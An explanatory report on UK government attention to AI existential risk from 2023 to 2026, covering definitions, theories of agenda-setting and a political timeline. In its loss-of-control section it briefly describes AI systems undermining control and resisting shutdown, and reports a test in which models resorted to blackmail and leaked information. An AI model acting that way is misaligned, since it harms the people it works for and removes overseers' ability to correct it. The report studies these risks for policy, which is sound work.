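# Why government attention to AI existential risk can change quickly: the UK from 2023 to 2026

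## What existential risk and government attention mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For a long time, mostly novelists and computer scientists discussed the idea. Since 2023, heads of government have discussed it as a matter of policy, and in the United Kingdom it has reached the top of the agenda twice, each time within months. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from 2022 to 2024, took it up in spring 2023 and hosted an international summit that November. The Labour government that followed gave more of its time to economic growth and security. In autumn 2026 Andy Burnham, by then the Labour prime minister, brought the subject back.

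### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for delegates to the 2023 summit, similarly defines it as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In 2023 these were chiefly the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, falls outside the definition because it cannot do a wide variety of tasks. As the most advanced models change, a policy on frontier AI applies to a different set of products each year, even if no one amends it.

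In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Under both definitions, the loss must be permanent. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as "endurable", meaning only that humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerged would be existential, even if millions of people survived.

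Human extinction, for example from a pandemic, is a narrower category than existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why existential catastrophe shouldn't be defined as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually in any universe that obeys the laws of thermodynamics, so only premature extinction can be the worry. Some outcomes that seem about as bad also leave people alive. For example, an oppressive regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, which would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction.

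Greaves's own approach is to count any event that is about as bad as premature extinction. Permanent disempowerment, the case AI raises most directly, is hard to classify this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists it as one of three existential endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of getting it back. The paper would count disempowerment even if people went on living in material prosperity. On Greaves's test, whether a comfortable humanity with no say over its future qualifies depends on how much value one thinks has been lost. Burnham's principle of November 2026, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", is closer to the Sienickis' view, though it is a political slogan and probably should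 not be read as a precise philosophical position.

Greaves also points out that people living just after a takeover that looked permanent could not be certain that it was. Ministers therefore cannot wait for a confirmed case before deciding how seriously to take the risk. They have to rely on probability estimates, expert judgement and smaller incidents. All three are open to dispute, and new estimates, opinions or incidents can emerge at any time.

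Catastrophic risk has a lower threshold than existential risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines a catastrophe as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. By that definition, Covid-19 was catastrophic but not existential, and a factory explosion that killed two hundred people would be neither.

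Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. How much damage follows is a separate matter. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed the existing ones and found that they differ on how capable the system must be, and on whether people could ever regain control. They propose sorting cases by severity and persistence, which yields three degrees:

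- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

They worry that officials without a clear definition of loss of control will raise false alarms over small failures and miss the early signs of large ones. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the term only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the paper, even the impossible cases would not always end in extinction or catastrophe.

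There are two broad routes to losing control of an AI system, which the House of Lords Library calls passive and active in a briefing for a debate in January 2026. On the passive route, people stop overseeing the system properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque to check, or because competitors are automating and nobody wants to fall behind. On the active route, the system undermines control, either because someone designed it to or because it has picked up goals its developers never intended. Some experts think either route could lead to an existential risk if the system held, or gained, power over something like weapons or finance. In 2023 the government's discussion paper called this possibility "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

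No real example fits the definition, but a hypothetical one would be a system that runs a country's payments, copies itself to computers abroad, and keeps running after its operators try to shut it down. The Lords Library briefing describes a real case that does not fit. Researchers gave AI models harmless business goals inside a fictional company, and some of the models resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information. The behaviour was alarming, but it happened in a test that the researchers had set up and could end.

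Discussions of existential risk often mention recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. The term would cover a system that designed, trained and tested its own successor, but not a programmer's use of an AI assistant to write part of the code for a new model. In the Prime Minister's Office's news release *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham describes it as systems that "could build themselves without human control". His phrase combines the process with the loss of control that people fear will result. A company could in principle let AI do nearly all of its research and still be able to stop it. The concern is that this ability would be hard to verify, and harder to keep, as each generation of systems built the next.

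Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss or harm to mental health. One example, mentioned in the 2023 discussion paper, is medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed patients in the United States. Present harms are distinct from what a future system might do if it escaped human control, but they can make such a catastrophe more likely. Ord calls anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, without being one itself, an existential risk factor. A present harm can be one if, for example, it weakens the institutions that would have to respond to something worse. Politicians make the connection more loosely. In The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham warns about systems that did not yet exist while citing evidence of a present harm, an AI-assisted cyberattack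 on the work and pensions ministry the week before.

### Attention, position and commitment

A government can change how much time it gives an issue, what it says about the issue, and what it has committed to do about it. News coverage tends to conflate these three.

Government attention is the share of ministers' and officials' limited time and agenda space that an issue receives. When Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of AI research on the last Saturday of November 2026, he could not give that time to hospitals or the public finances. Attention tends to hold steady for long periods and then jump, and political scientists have tried to explain this pattern with several theories.

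A government's position is what it says it believes or intends. A government can publish a document without taking a position. For example, the UK government published the 2023 discussion paper on its website with a notice that the paper did not represent a policy position.

A commitment, as used here, is something that takes effort to reverse, such as money, a public body, a law or an international agreement. Politicians use the word for almost any promise. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and the new government reaffirmed the promise that July. By January 2026, the Lords Library noted, it had published no such bill. This report therefore treats the promise as a position rather than a commitment. Commitments also differ in strength. A chancellor can cut a spending line at the next Budget and a minister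 can reorganise a unit inside a department, but repealing an Act of Parliament takes another Act.

Burnham's announcements of 30 November 2026 contained all three. He created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. This is a change in attention because it reserves senior ministers' time for the subject. The principle that humans must retain control is a position. The Budget had added £500 million for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and better protection for local councils, schools and hospitals. That money is a commitment, although the Prime Minister's Office gave no breakdown and the share for testing frontier AI could be small. His proposed international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", remains a position until other governments sign it.

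Three invented cases show how far apart these things can drift.

Suppose a prime minister gives a speech warning that AI could end human civilisation. The speech leads the evening news, but no money, public body or bill comes with it. The government's position has changed, but its attention has risen only for the time it took to write the speech and answer questions about it. The government has made no new commitment, so a successor who disagreed would have no spending, institution or law to undo.

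Suppose the Treasury gives a government laboratory £150 million over four years to test AI models. The funding appears in a table deep inside a spending document, and no minister mentions it. A few officials have spent some weeks on the plan, the government's public position has not changed, and most journalists will miss the story. Yet the laboratory can now hire staff and sign leases, and closing it two years later would mean redundancies and a dispute with the scientists.

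In the last case, a law passes after attention has faded. Ministers promise a bill at the height of public alarm, officials take two years to draft it, and by the time Parliament passes it, the newspapers and the cabinet have moved on to a housing crisis. Commitment is then at its highest while attention is close to its lowest point. Anyone who had tracked the issue by counting speeches would conclude that the government had lost interest, even though it acquired legal duties that year.

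### How the UK government works

The prime minister leads the government from 10 Downing Street, and "No 10" means the prime minister's office and its advisers. Departments do most of the work. Each is led by politicians (a secretary of state and several junior ministers) and has a larger staff of permanent officials. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is mainly responsible for AI. The Treasury controls the money through annual Budgets and through Spending Reviews, which set departments' funding for several years.

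A white paper sets out a government's proposals, often ahead of legislation, and has no legal force. The 2023 white paper on AI, for example, gave existing regulators principles to apply and created no new law. A written ministerial statement is a formal announcement that a minister places on Parliament's record without a debate. The King's Speech opens each session of Parliament. Ministers write the speech, and the monarch reads it out, including a list of planned laws. The government may introduce a bill on that list late or not at all.

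Select committees are cross-party groups of members of Parliament, and most committees follow the work of one department. They question ministers and publish reports, but cannot make policy. The Liaison Committee consists of the chairs of the House of Commons committees and questions the prime minister a few times a year. Burnham made his November 2026 remarks to this committee.

AISI is the government's AI testing and research body. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. It is part of the science department, tests models for dangerous behaviour, and researches ways of keeping AI systems under control. It also advises the prime minister directly. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times reported AISI's warning that current safety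 methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. AISI is not a regulator, and Burnham asked the companies to work with it.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. A new taskforce already had £100 million. In October, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, he gave a speech promising honesty about the dangers. On 1 and 2 November he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments signed a declaration on AI safety and he launched AISI. Government attention then declined gradually. In May 2024 Sunak's government signed a further declaration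 after a summit in Seoul, and in July the new Labour government promised binding rules in its first King's Speech, but no bill followed. In February 2025 ministers declined to sign the communiqué of the Paris AI summit and, within days, renamed AISI to stress security. That June the Guardian reported a further delay to AI legislation, and in December the science secretary, Liz Kendall, would not commit to an AI bill. Attention returned in autumn 2026. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, announced the Cabinet committee, and said he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes on the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

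## Why government attention moves in jumps

Governments were suddenly taking up issues and then dropping them long before frontier AI. Pollution, nuclear power and crime all had quiet years followed by a rush of activity. Political scientists built their theories of government attention on cases like these, mostly from the United States. The theories differ over how much of a jump comes from events and how much from the way governments and the public handle information.

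### The issue-attention cycle

Around 1970, Americans' concern about the environment grew much faster than the environment itself was changing. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that this was normal. In his view, public interest in most major domestic problems goes through five stages, almost always in the same order:

1. Before discovery, the problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public pays little attention.
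2. Dramatic events, or something else, alarm the public. People are also confident that society can solve the problem fairly quickly.
3. People gradually learn that a solution would cost a great deal of money and require sacrifices from large groups.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject that frightens them, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering the second stage.
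5. The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the institutions that governments created at the height of interest usually survive.

Attention to a problem rises when people are alarmed by it and optimistic about solving it, and stops rising when they realize how much they would have to give up to solve it. Downs expected them to have to give up a lot, because many problems are by-products of arrangements people like. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, but they also give millions of people mobility.

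Downs did not think every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do tend to have three features: most people do not suffer much from the problem themselves, the arrangements behind it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Existential risk from AI partly fits. Nobody has yet suffered an existential catastrophe, and many people and companies profit from AI. But Downs thought conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards, as with poverty and malnutrition in the United States. AI models have become much more capable since the public noticed them, so a second wave of alarm about AI may concern a bigger problem than the first.

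Downs based the cycle on his own impressions and left it unclear whether governments act before or after the public learns the cost. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, explain that the order matters because an agency founded during the enthusiasm remains after the enthusiasm fades. They tested the idea on 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, sorting them into new bodies, replacements and abolitions. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For the environment, 67 per cent of the changes came in the 1970s. In the five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. Organisational change peaked during or just after the peaks in public concern.

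Peters and Hogwood's results support Downs's claim that institutions outlast attention, as AISI outlasted the summit at which Sunak launched it. They are little help in judging how fast attention declines, because Peters and Hogwood counted by decade and attention to AI in Britain rose and fell within about two years. It would be evidence against Downs's cycle if an issue with all three features stayed at the top of the agenda for years after its costs had become clear. But even this test is weak, because Downs let the stages vary in length and allowed for attention to revive at the end.

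### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), studied people in and around government rather than the wider public. He described policymaking as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials learn from statistics, crises or complaints that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before any minister wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, lobbying and the national mood.

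A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. A new problem or a political change usually opens the window. Someone who has been waiting with a proposal, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, then presents it as the answer. The window closes when ministers feel they have dealt with the problem, when they try to deal with it and fail, when the crisis leaves the news, or when new people take office.

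In Kingdon's theory, policy change requires a workable proposal as well as alarm about a problem. If a briefing on AI frightens a prime minister but nobody has worked out what the government could do, the window may close before the government does more than give a speech. The theory would look wrong if governments often made large policy changes without a worked-out proposal. It would also be much less useful if problems, proposals and politics always moved together.

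According to Mowl's MIT course notes on the book, Kingdon found that crises affected transport policy more than health policy, partly because transport is normally less visible to the public and partly because the damage is more concentrated. Personal experiences and powerful symbols mostly reinforced concerns that policymakers already had.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared four types: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Their political effects differed considerably. The Exxon Valdez oil spill caused visible damage, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over legislation on cleaning up spills. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, as Birkland describes it, had intangible effects in a field that was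 already highly polarised, and its results were less concrete. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later encyclopedia article, also notes that the effects of focusing events vary over time and between fields.

Birkland's theory therefore ties the rise in attention to visible harm. Attention should fade as the damage is repaired and news coverage declines, unless an organised group can use the event in its campaign. Evidence that disasters with obvious damage affect the agenda no more than obscure ones would count against the theory.

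Existential risk fits this theory awkwardly because only smaller incidents can serve as warnings. A minister can point to an AI-assisted cyberattack, but a sceptic can fairly reply that it is weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction.

### Punctuated equilibrium

Kingdon and Birkland help explain why an issue comes up in a particular month. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed the theory of punctuated equilibrium in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) to explain why the same political system produces both long stability and dramatic change. A punctuation is a sudden large change in attention or policy after a long period of small changes.

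According to this theory, subsystems control most policy. These are small groups of officials, companies and specialists who share an understanding of their issue. They keep outsiders away partly by how they describe the issue. They may portray it as dull, or as so technical that only experts can contribute (Cairney, *Understanding Public Policy*, 2011). Inside the group, pressure for change meets resistance and dies down. Political scientists call this negative feedback.

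The arrangement can break when a different picture of the issue takes hold. Outsiders become interested and take the issue to other places, such as a legislature, a court or the prime minister's office, and each new participant attracts more. This is positive feedback, in which change leads to further change. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) gives the example of nuclear power. In 1955, Americans expected it to make electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later they were just as sure that it was dangerous. *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) uses the term "subsystem collapse" for cases in which people who do not generally support an industry force their way into decisions about it.

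The busy period ends when a new group settles around the new policy and the issue becomes technical again, but policy does not go back to where it was. Downs also expected new programmes and policies to survive, and the issue to get more attention on average than before its discovery. Baumgartner and Jones would be wrong if policy mostly changed at a steady pace, or if dramatic changes usually happened without new participants or a new understanding of the issue.

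### Friction and thresholds

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) describes policymakers bombarded with information by agencies, academics, journalists and lobbyists, most of whom want something. Policymakers don't have time to deal with it all, so they ignore most of it and then overreact to some of it.

Friction is whatever delays a government's response to new information, such as full agendas, procedure and habit. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner trace it to four kinds of cost. Cognitive costs arise because people do not know they have a decision to make. Information costs come from finding out what they need to know to make it, decision costs from reaching agreement, and transaction costs from carrying it out. For AI in Britain, these might be a minister who has never thought about loss of control, months of testing at AISI,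 an argument with the Treasury, and the drafting of a bill.

An example shows how friction turns steady pressure into a jump. Suppose the evidence for a risk grows by 2 units a month. The government acts only when the gap between the evidence and its policy reaches 10 units, and then closes the gap completely. In a second version, a shock adds 4 units in the third month.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
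|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, steady evidence | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10, government acts |
| Gap, shock of 4 in month 3 | 2 | 4 | 10, government acts | 2 | 4 |

With steady evidence, policy doesn't change for four months and then jumps by 10 in the fifth, though nothing special happens that month. With the shock, the jump comes two months earlier. The shock set the date, and a journalist would probably say it caused the jump, but 6 of the 10 units had built up beforehand. If the same shock had come in the first month, the gap would have been 6, then 8, then 10, and the government would still have acted in the third month, two months after the shock and with no visible trigger.

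Without friction the government would have moved by 2 units every month and nobody would have noticed a turning point.

Jones and Baumgartner ran a more realistic version on a computer for a million periods. In each period, the program draws a random positive or negative signal. The simulated government responds fully if the accumulated signal passes a threshold and only partly otherwise. The unanswered part carries over, though a later signal in the opposite direction can cancel it, as when a scare fades. Whenever friction was appreciable, the simulation produced a great many tiny changes and a few very large ones, a pattern that disappeared when they removed the friction.

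They also argue that friction can weaken once a signal is strong. People who would block a small change may give up or join its supporters when a large one looks likely. To model this, they make the response proportional to the cube of the signal, so doubling the signal makes the response eight times as large.

Attention falls once the government has caught up, or thinks it has, because pressure has been building on other issues in the meantime. The article cites the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq as a case where the information had been available all along. American policymakers had plenty of signs of trouble but treated the matter as irrelevant until the photographs came out.

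### How to measure a jump

The friction theory makes a claim about the whole pattern of policy changes, and researchers can test it with a statistic called kurtosis. To calculate it, they take the average of the changes, raise each change's distance from that average to the fourth power, average the results (the fourth central moment), and divide by the square of the variance:

kurtosis = fourth central moment ÷ variance²

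A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. A much higher value means that most changes are very small and a few are extreme.

Two governments' attention to an issue can have the same variance even if only one government's attention moves in jumps. Kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the square of the variance, can distinguish them. For example, the first government's attention might change by +1 in nine years, −1 in nine years, +9 in one year and −9 in another. The average change is 0, the variance is (18 × 1 + 2 × 81) ÷ 20 = 9, and the fourth moment is (18 × 1 + 2 × 6,561) ÷ 20 = 657, so kurtosis is 657 ÷ 9², or about 8.1. If the second government's attention changes by +3 in ten years and −3 in ten years, the variance is also 9, but the fourth moment is 81 and kurtosis is 1.

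Jones and Baumgartner use the bell curve as their benchmark because of the central limit theorem, which says roughly that the sum of many independent influences of similar weight follows a bell curve, even if the separate influences do not. A government that weighed many indicators sensibly should therefore produce changes with a kurtosis near 3, the value for a bell curve. They checked this by adding up five random indicators, none of which followed a bell curve. Kurtosis was 2.94 when the indicators had equal weights, and 5.65 when one had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each. The friction theory would have failed if changes in US federal spending from 1947 to 2003 had followed a bell curve, but they had far more tiny and extreme values than a bell curve allows.

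A handful of observations can determine kurtosis, as the two changes of 9 do in the example above. Kurtosis also does not indicate when the next jump will come or which issue it will concern.

### The UK record

The King's or Queen's Speech is an unusually good source for studying government attention in Britain. The dataset description *Policy Priorities of UK Governments* calls it "a serious list of legislative intentions". Space in the speech is limited, so a sentence on one subject usually means one fewer on another.

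John and Jennings (2010), in *Punctuations and Turning Points in British Politics*, analysed the speeches from 1940 to 2005. Two researchers independently assigned each statement to one of 21 policy topics and then settled their disagreements. John and Jennings calculated the percentage change in each topic's share of the speech from one year to the next. The 997 changes, which exclude cases in which a topic stayed at zero, had a kurtosis of 19.21, far above the 3 of a bell curve.

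They also listed the largest rises, 27 cases in which attention to a topic grew by more than 250 per cent. Attention to energy rose by 490 per cent after the oil crisis of 1973, and attention to the environment rose by 367 per cent in 1989, when the Green Party did well in the European elections. Six of the 27 rises came with a change of party in government, which happened in only 9 per cent of the years. A new party therefore seems to make a jump more likely, though those six rises came from just four speeches. The other 21 happened under the party already in power, as did both turns towards existential risk.

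Some of the large percentages reflect small changes. If a topic goes from one statement to four in a speech of eighty, its share rises by 300 per cent, though the government has added only three statements. A topic that disappears falls by only 100 per cent. The speech can also omit widely debated issues. John and Jennings found no sign in it of the intense debate over the Iraq War in 2002 and 2003.

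A yearly speech is also too infrequent a measure for AI. Prime ministers sometimes leave office soon after one, and the data for that year then reflect their programme rather than their successor's. In 1990, John Major replaced Margaret Thatcher three weeks after the Queen had read out Thatcher's programme. Dods Political Intelligence's *Does Starmer's King's Speech tell us anything about the next Prime Minister's domestic agenda?* discusses that case and the similar one of 1956–57, when Harold Macmillan inherited Anthony Eden's programme.

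John and Jennings also measured how evenly each speech covered different topics, using entropy, which is 0 if the whole speech is about one topic and 3.04 if all 21 topics get equal space. Entropy peaked in the mid-1960s, fell as economic trouble and the Cold War took up more of the speeches, and rose again after the early 1990s. General elections, parties and individual prime ministers had no detectable effect on it. A new issue such as AI may get attention more easily when the economy is doing well, whoever is in office.

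*The Agenda of British Government*, by Jennings, Bevan and John, extended the record of speeches back to 1911 and forward to 2008. *What Are Policy Punctuations* (John and Bevan, 2012) examines large changes in the government's legislative agenda over the same period and what those changes consist of. Their content matters when counting laws, because a year with many new Acts on a subject could reflect a change of direction, or lawyers tidying up old statutes while ministers paid attention to something else.

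Some rises in attention are slower. Jennings (2017) describes how crime went from a marginal concern in 1979 to a central one by 1997. That was quick compared with the long period of stability before it, but it took eighteen years, and the two main parties competed over the issue. Sunak's and Burnham's turns to AI took months, and neither followed an election fought over existential risk.

### Friction in London and Washington

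A UK prime minister normally leads the party with a majority in the House of Commons, and can usually get a bill through if the party holds together. A US president needs both chambers of Congress to pass a bill, and opponents may control one or both. Britain has few of what political scientists call veto points, stages at which someone can block a change. A prime minister can also set up a Cabinet committee or reorganise part of a department without passing a law.

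Scholars disagree about what this does to policy. A traditional view is that British governments lurch because nobody can stop them, and its defenders cite policy disasters such as the local tax reforms under Thatcher. According to the friction theory, obstacles cause the lurches because pressure builds up behind them, so less friction should mean smaller and more frequent changes. In the threshold example, a government that acted at a gap of 4 rather than 10 would move every second month, by 4 units at a time.

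The evidence somewhat supports the friction theory but does not settle the matter. John and Jennings compared their kurtosis of 19.21 for Britain with 40.10 for the US president's State of the Union address. British attention is less jumpy, as the theory would suggest, but still much jumpier than it would be if changes followed a bell curve. They suggest that Britain may have another kind of friction, from a small and secretive governing elite with settled habits. Kurtosis was 23.2 before 1979, when that elite was at its strongest, and 7.4 afterwards. The comparison with the US is rather weak evidence, though. A president can mention a subject in a speech without Congress's consent, so Congress's veto points can explain the difference only indirectly.

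Comparisons within a country are more persuasive. Baumgartner (2009) found that in each country studied, kurtosis was higher in institutions where decisions were harder to make. Speeches are easy to make, while laws need drafting, agreement between departments and parliamentary time. A British prime minister should therefore be able to change position on AI quickly, while legislation takes much longer and may never pass. The absence of Labour's AI bill is consistent with this, but a single bill is weak evidence.

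### When the evidence itself moves fast

A simpler explanation is that governments may pay sudden attention to AI because of strong new evidence about it. A sensible government would react strongly to such evidence, and explaining that reaction would not require a theory of boredom, windows or friction.

Jones and Baumgartner accept that events can explain any particular jump, but argue that they can't explain the overall pattern, since many separate influences should add up to a bell curve. This argument works well for a whole national budget but less well for AI. The bell curve comes from the central limit theorem, which requires many influences that are fairly independent and similar in weight. Evidence about AI tends to arrive together, because a single new model can change test results, expert opinion and the number of incidents within weeks. If one indicator, such as the capability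 of the best models, matters most, a government would be right to give it most of the weight. Its attention would then jump as much as the indicator did, even if nobody had made a mistake.

Growth that speeds up can also look like a jump, even without any friction. Suppose the evidence doubles every month, from 1 to 32 over five months, and government attention keeps pace exactly. Attention then rises by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so more than half of the total increase comes in the last month.

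The two explanations predict different behaviour at the beginning and end of such a period. A government that simply follows the evidence makes small changes early on, while one with a high threshold makes none. A government that follows the evidence should also lose interest only when the evidence weakens. Ministers gave existential risk less attention after 2023 although AI models kept improving, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were simply following the evidence. That idea could still be right if they had good reason to think the danger smaller than it had seemed, for example because forecasts of imminent disaster had not come true. Even then, better models would have suggested more danger and the failed forecasts less, so one would expect attention to waver rather than decline steadily.

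Fast-moving evidence is probably a large part of why attention to AI rises. It does much less to explain why it falls.

### What the theories predict in advance

Critics can object, with some justification, that these theories explain shifts only after they have happened. After a big policy change, a researcher can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a willing minister, and call the combination a policy window. If "focusing event" just meant an event that got attention, the term would explain nothing. Downs's theory allows for occasional revivals of interest, so it could fit almost any pattern of attention.

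None of the theories can be used to predict the month in which a prime minister will next take up AI. Researchers can still test them if they write down what each implies before looking at the record. Birkland's approach makes this easier because researchers can judge whether an event was sudden, rare and harmful without knowing how politicians reacted.

| Theory | Timing | Trigger | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
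| Issue-attention cycle | Soon after the public becomes alarmed | Dramatic events, with confidence that a solution exists | Gradual, once people see the cost; institutions survive |
| Three streams | When a proposal is ready and politics allows it | A new problem or a political change | Quick, after action, failure or a change of personnel |
| Focusing events | Within days or weeks of the event | Sudden, visible harm | As the damage and the news coverage fade |
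| Punctuated equilibrium | After a long quiet period | A new picture of the issue, with new participants | Into a new stable policy, different from the old one |
| Friction | Late, after pressure has built up | Possibly something small | When the government has caught up or another issue presses harder |
| Fast-moving evidence | As soon as the evidence changes | Strong new evidence | Only if the evidence weakens |

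Several of these theories could be true at once. A focusing event can release pressure that friction has held back and open a window for a proposal that officials wrote years earlier. But some facts would rule out a theory in a particular case. If a government makes a large change without a recent harm, focusing events did not cause it. If a government closes its new institutions as soon as the headlines stop, Downs's claim that such institutions outlast public attention was wrong in that case. If a prime minister takes up AI in the same week that strong new evidence appears, after years of small, regular adjustments, friction is not needed to explain the change.

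## How UK attention rose in 2023 and fell back by 2025

In March 2023 the UK government's policy was to encourage the use of AI and regulate it lightly. By November, Sunak was chairing an international summit on how AI might go catastrophically wrong. The order of events between those months matters, because an event can't have caused a decision that ministers made before it happened.

### From the white paper to the summit

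Existential risk had appeared in government documents before 2023. Boris Johnson's government wrote in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, if its goals were not aligned with human goals. Most of the strategy was about investment, skills and regulation.

The UK government's white paper of 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, had similar priorities. It mentioned existential risks from AGI in a box about a proposed unit for monitoring risks, and classed them, along with biosecurity, as "high impact but low probability". Another box gave hypothetical examples of harm, none of which involved anyone losing control of an AI system: deepfake pornography, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, biased lending, intrusive home devices,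 disinformation and cyberattacks.

Ministers thought it would be "premature" to write specific rules for large language models. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, at first without any legal duty to do so. But ministers promised to monitor these models closely, and suggested that companies might one day have to report any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

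That month ministers also announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses. The case for it was mostly about competitiveness. Tech Monitor quoted a BT executive, Adrian Joseph, who had recently warned MPs of an "AI arms race" that Britain could lose. On 24 April Sunak gave the taskforce £100 million. According to the government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. The plan treated safety mainly as a way to win public trust and get more people using AI, although the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also called safety the greatest capability the country could develop. At the end of April the government was paying a lot of attention to AI, but there was little sign that it was focusing on existential risk.

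The change came in May 2023. On 18 May, Sunak promised "guardrails" and mentioned threats including job losses and disinformation, according to LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023). Six days later he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement included existential threats among the risks.

The fullest account of that meeting is TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). After a polite conversation about the economy, Sunak surprised his three visitors by turning to the risks of AI. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that he asked why they had signed a worrying declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit he was planning for November and got them to agree to let the government test their models before release.

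The declaration in this account sounds like the one-sentence statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, but that statement came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, since the organisers had to collect signatures before publishing it. Alternatively, TIME's sources may have combined two separate memories, as the article appeared about twenty months after the meeting.

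More than 350 scientists and executives signed the statement, which called for "the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority. The next day, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the British government as "keenly light touch". A week later, *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (Sanchez-Graells, 2023) said that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. Sanchez-Graells may well have been right about such claims in general, but this statement came too late to explain the wording of 24 May or, if TIME is right about the invitation, the summit. It could still have helped Sunak win support for the summit abroad.

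Sunak announced the summit in early June, on his first visit to the White House as prime minister. On 12 June he told a technology conference in London about the companies' promise of early access. On 18 June he appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had argued in the Financial Times that April for slowing the race to build "God-like AI". The government made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit, according to its press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The taskforce's £100 million was the same money as in April, so Sunak had redirected a commitment he had originally made largely for economic reasons. The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website.

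### What the Bletchley Declaration committed governments to

Two weeks before the summit, Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (2023). He mostly succeeded. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, and refers to unintended "issues of control". It does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

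Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union supported the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. They resolved to:

- identify the risks they all worried about and build a shared scientific understanding of them
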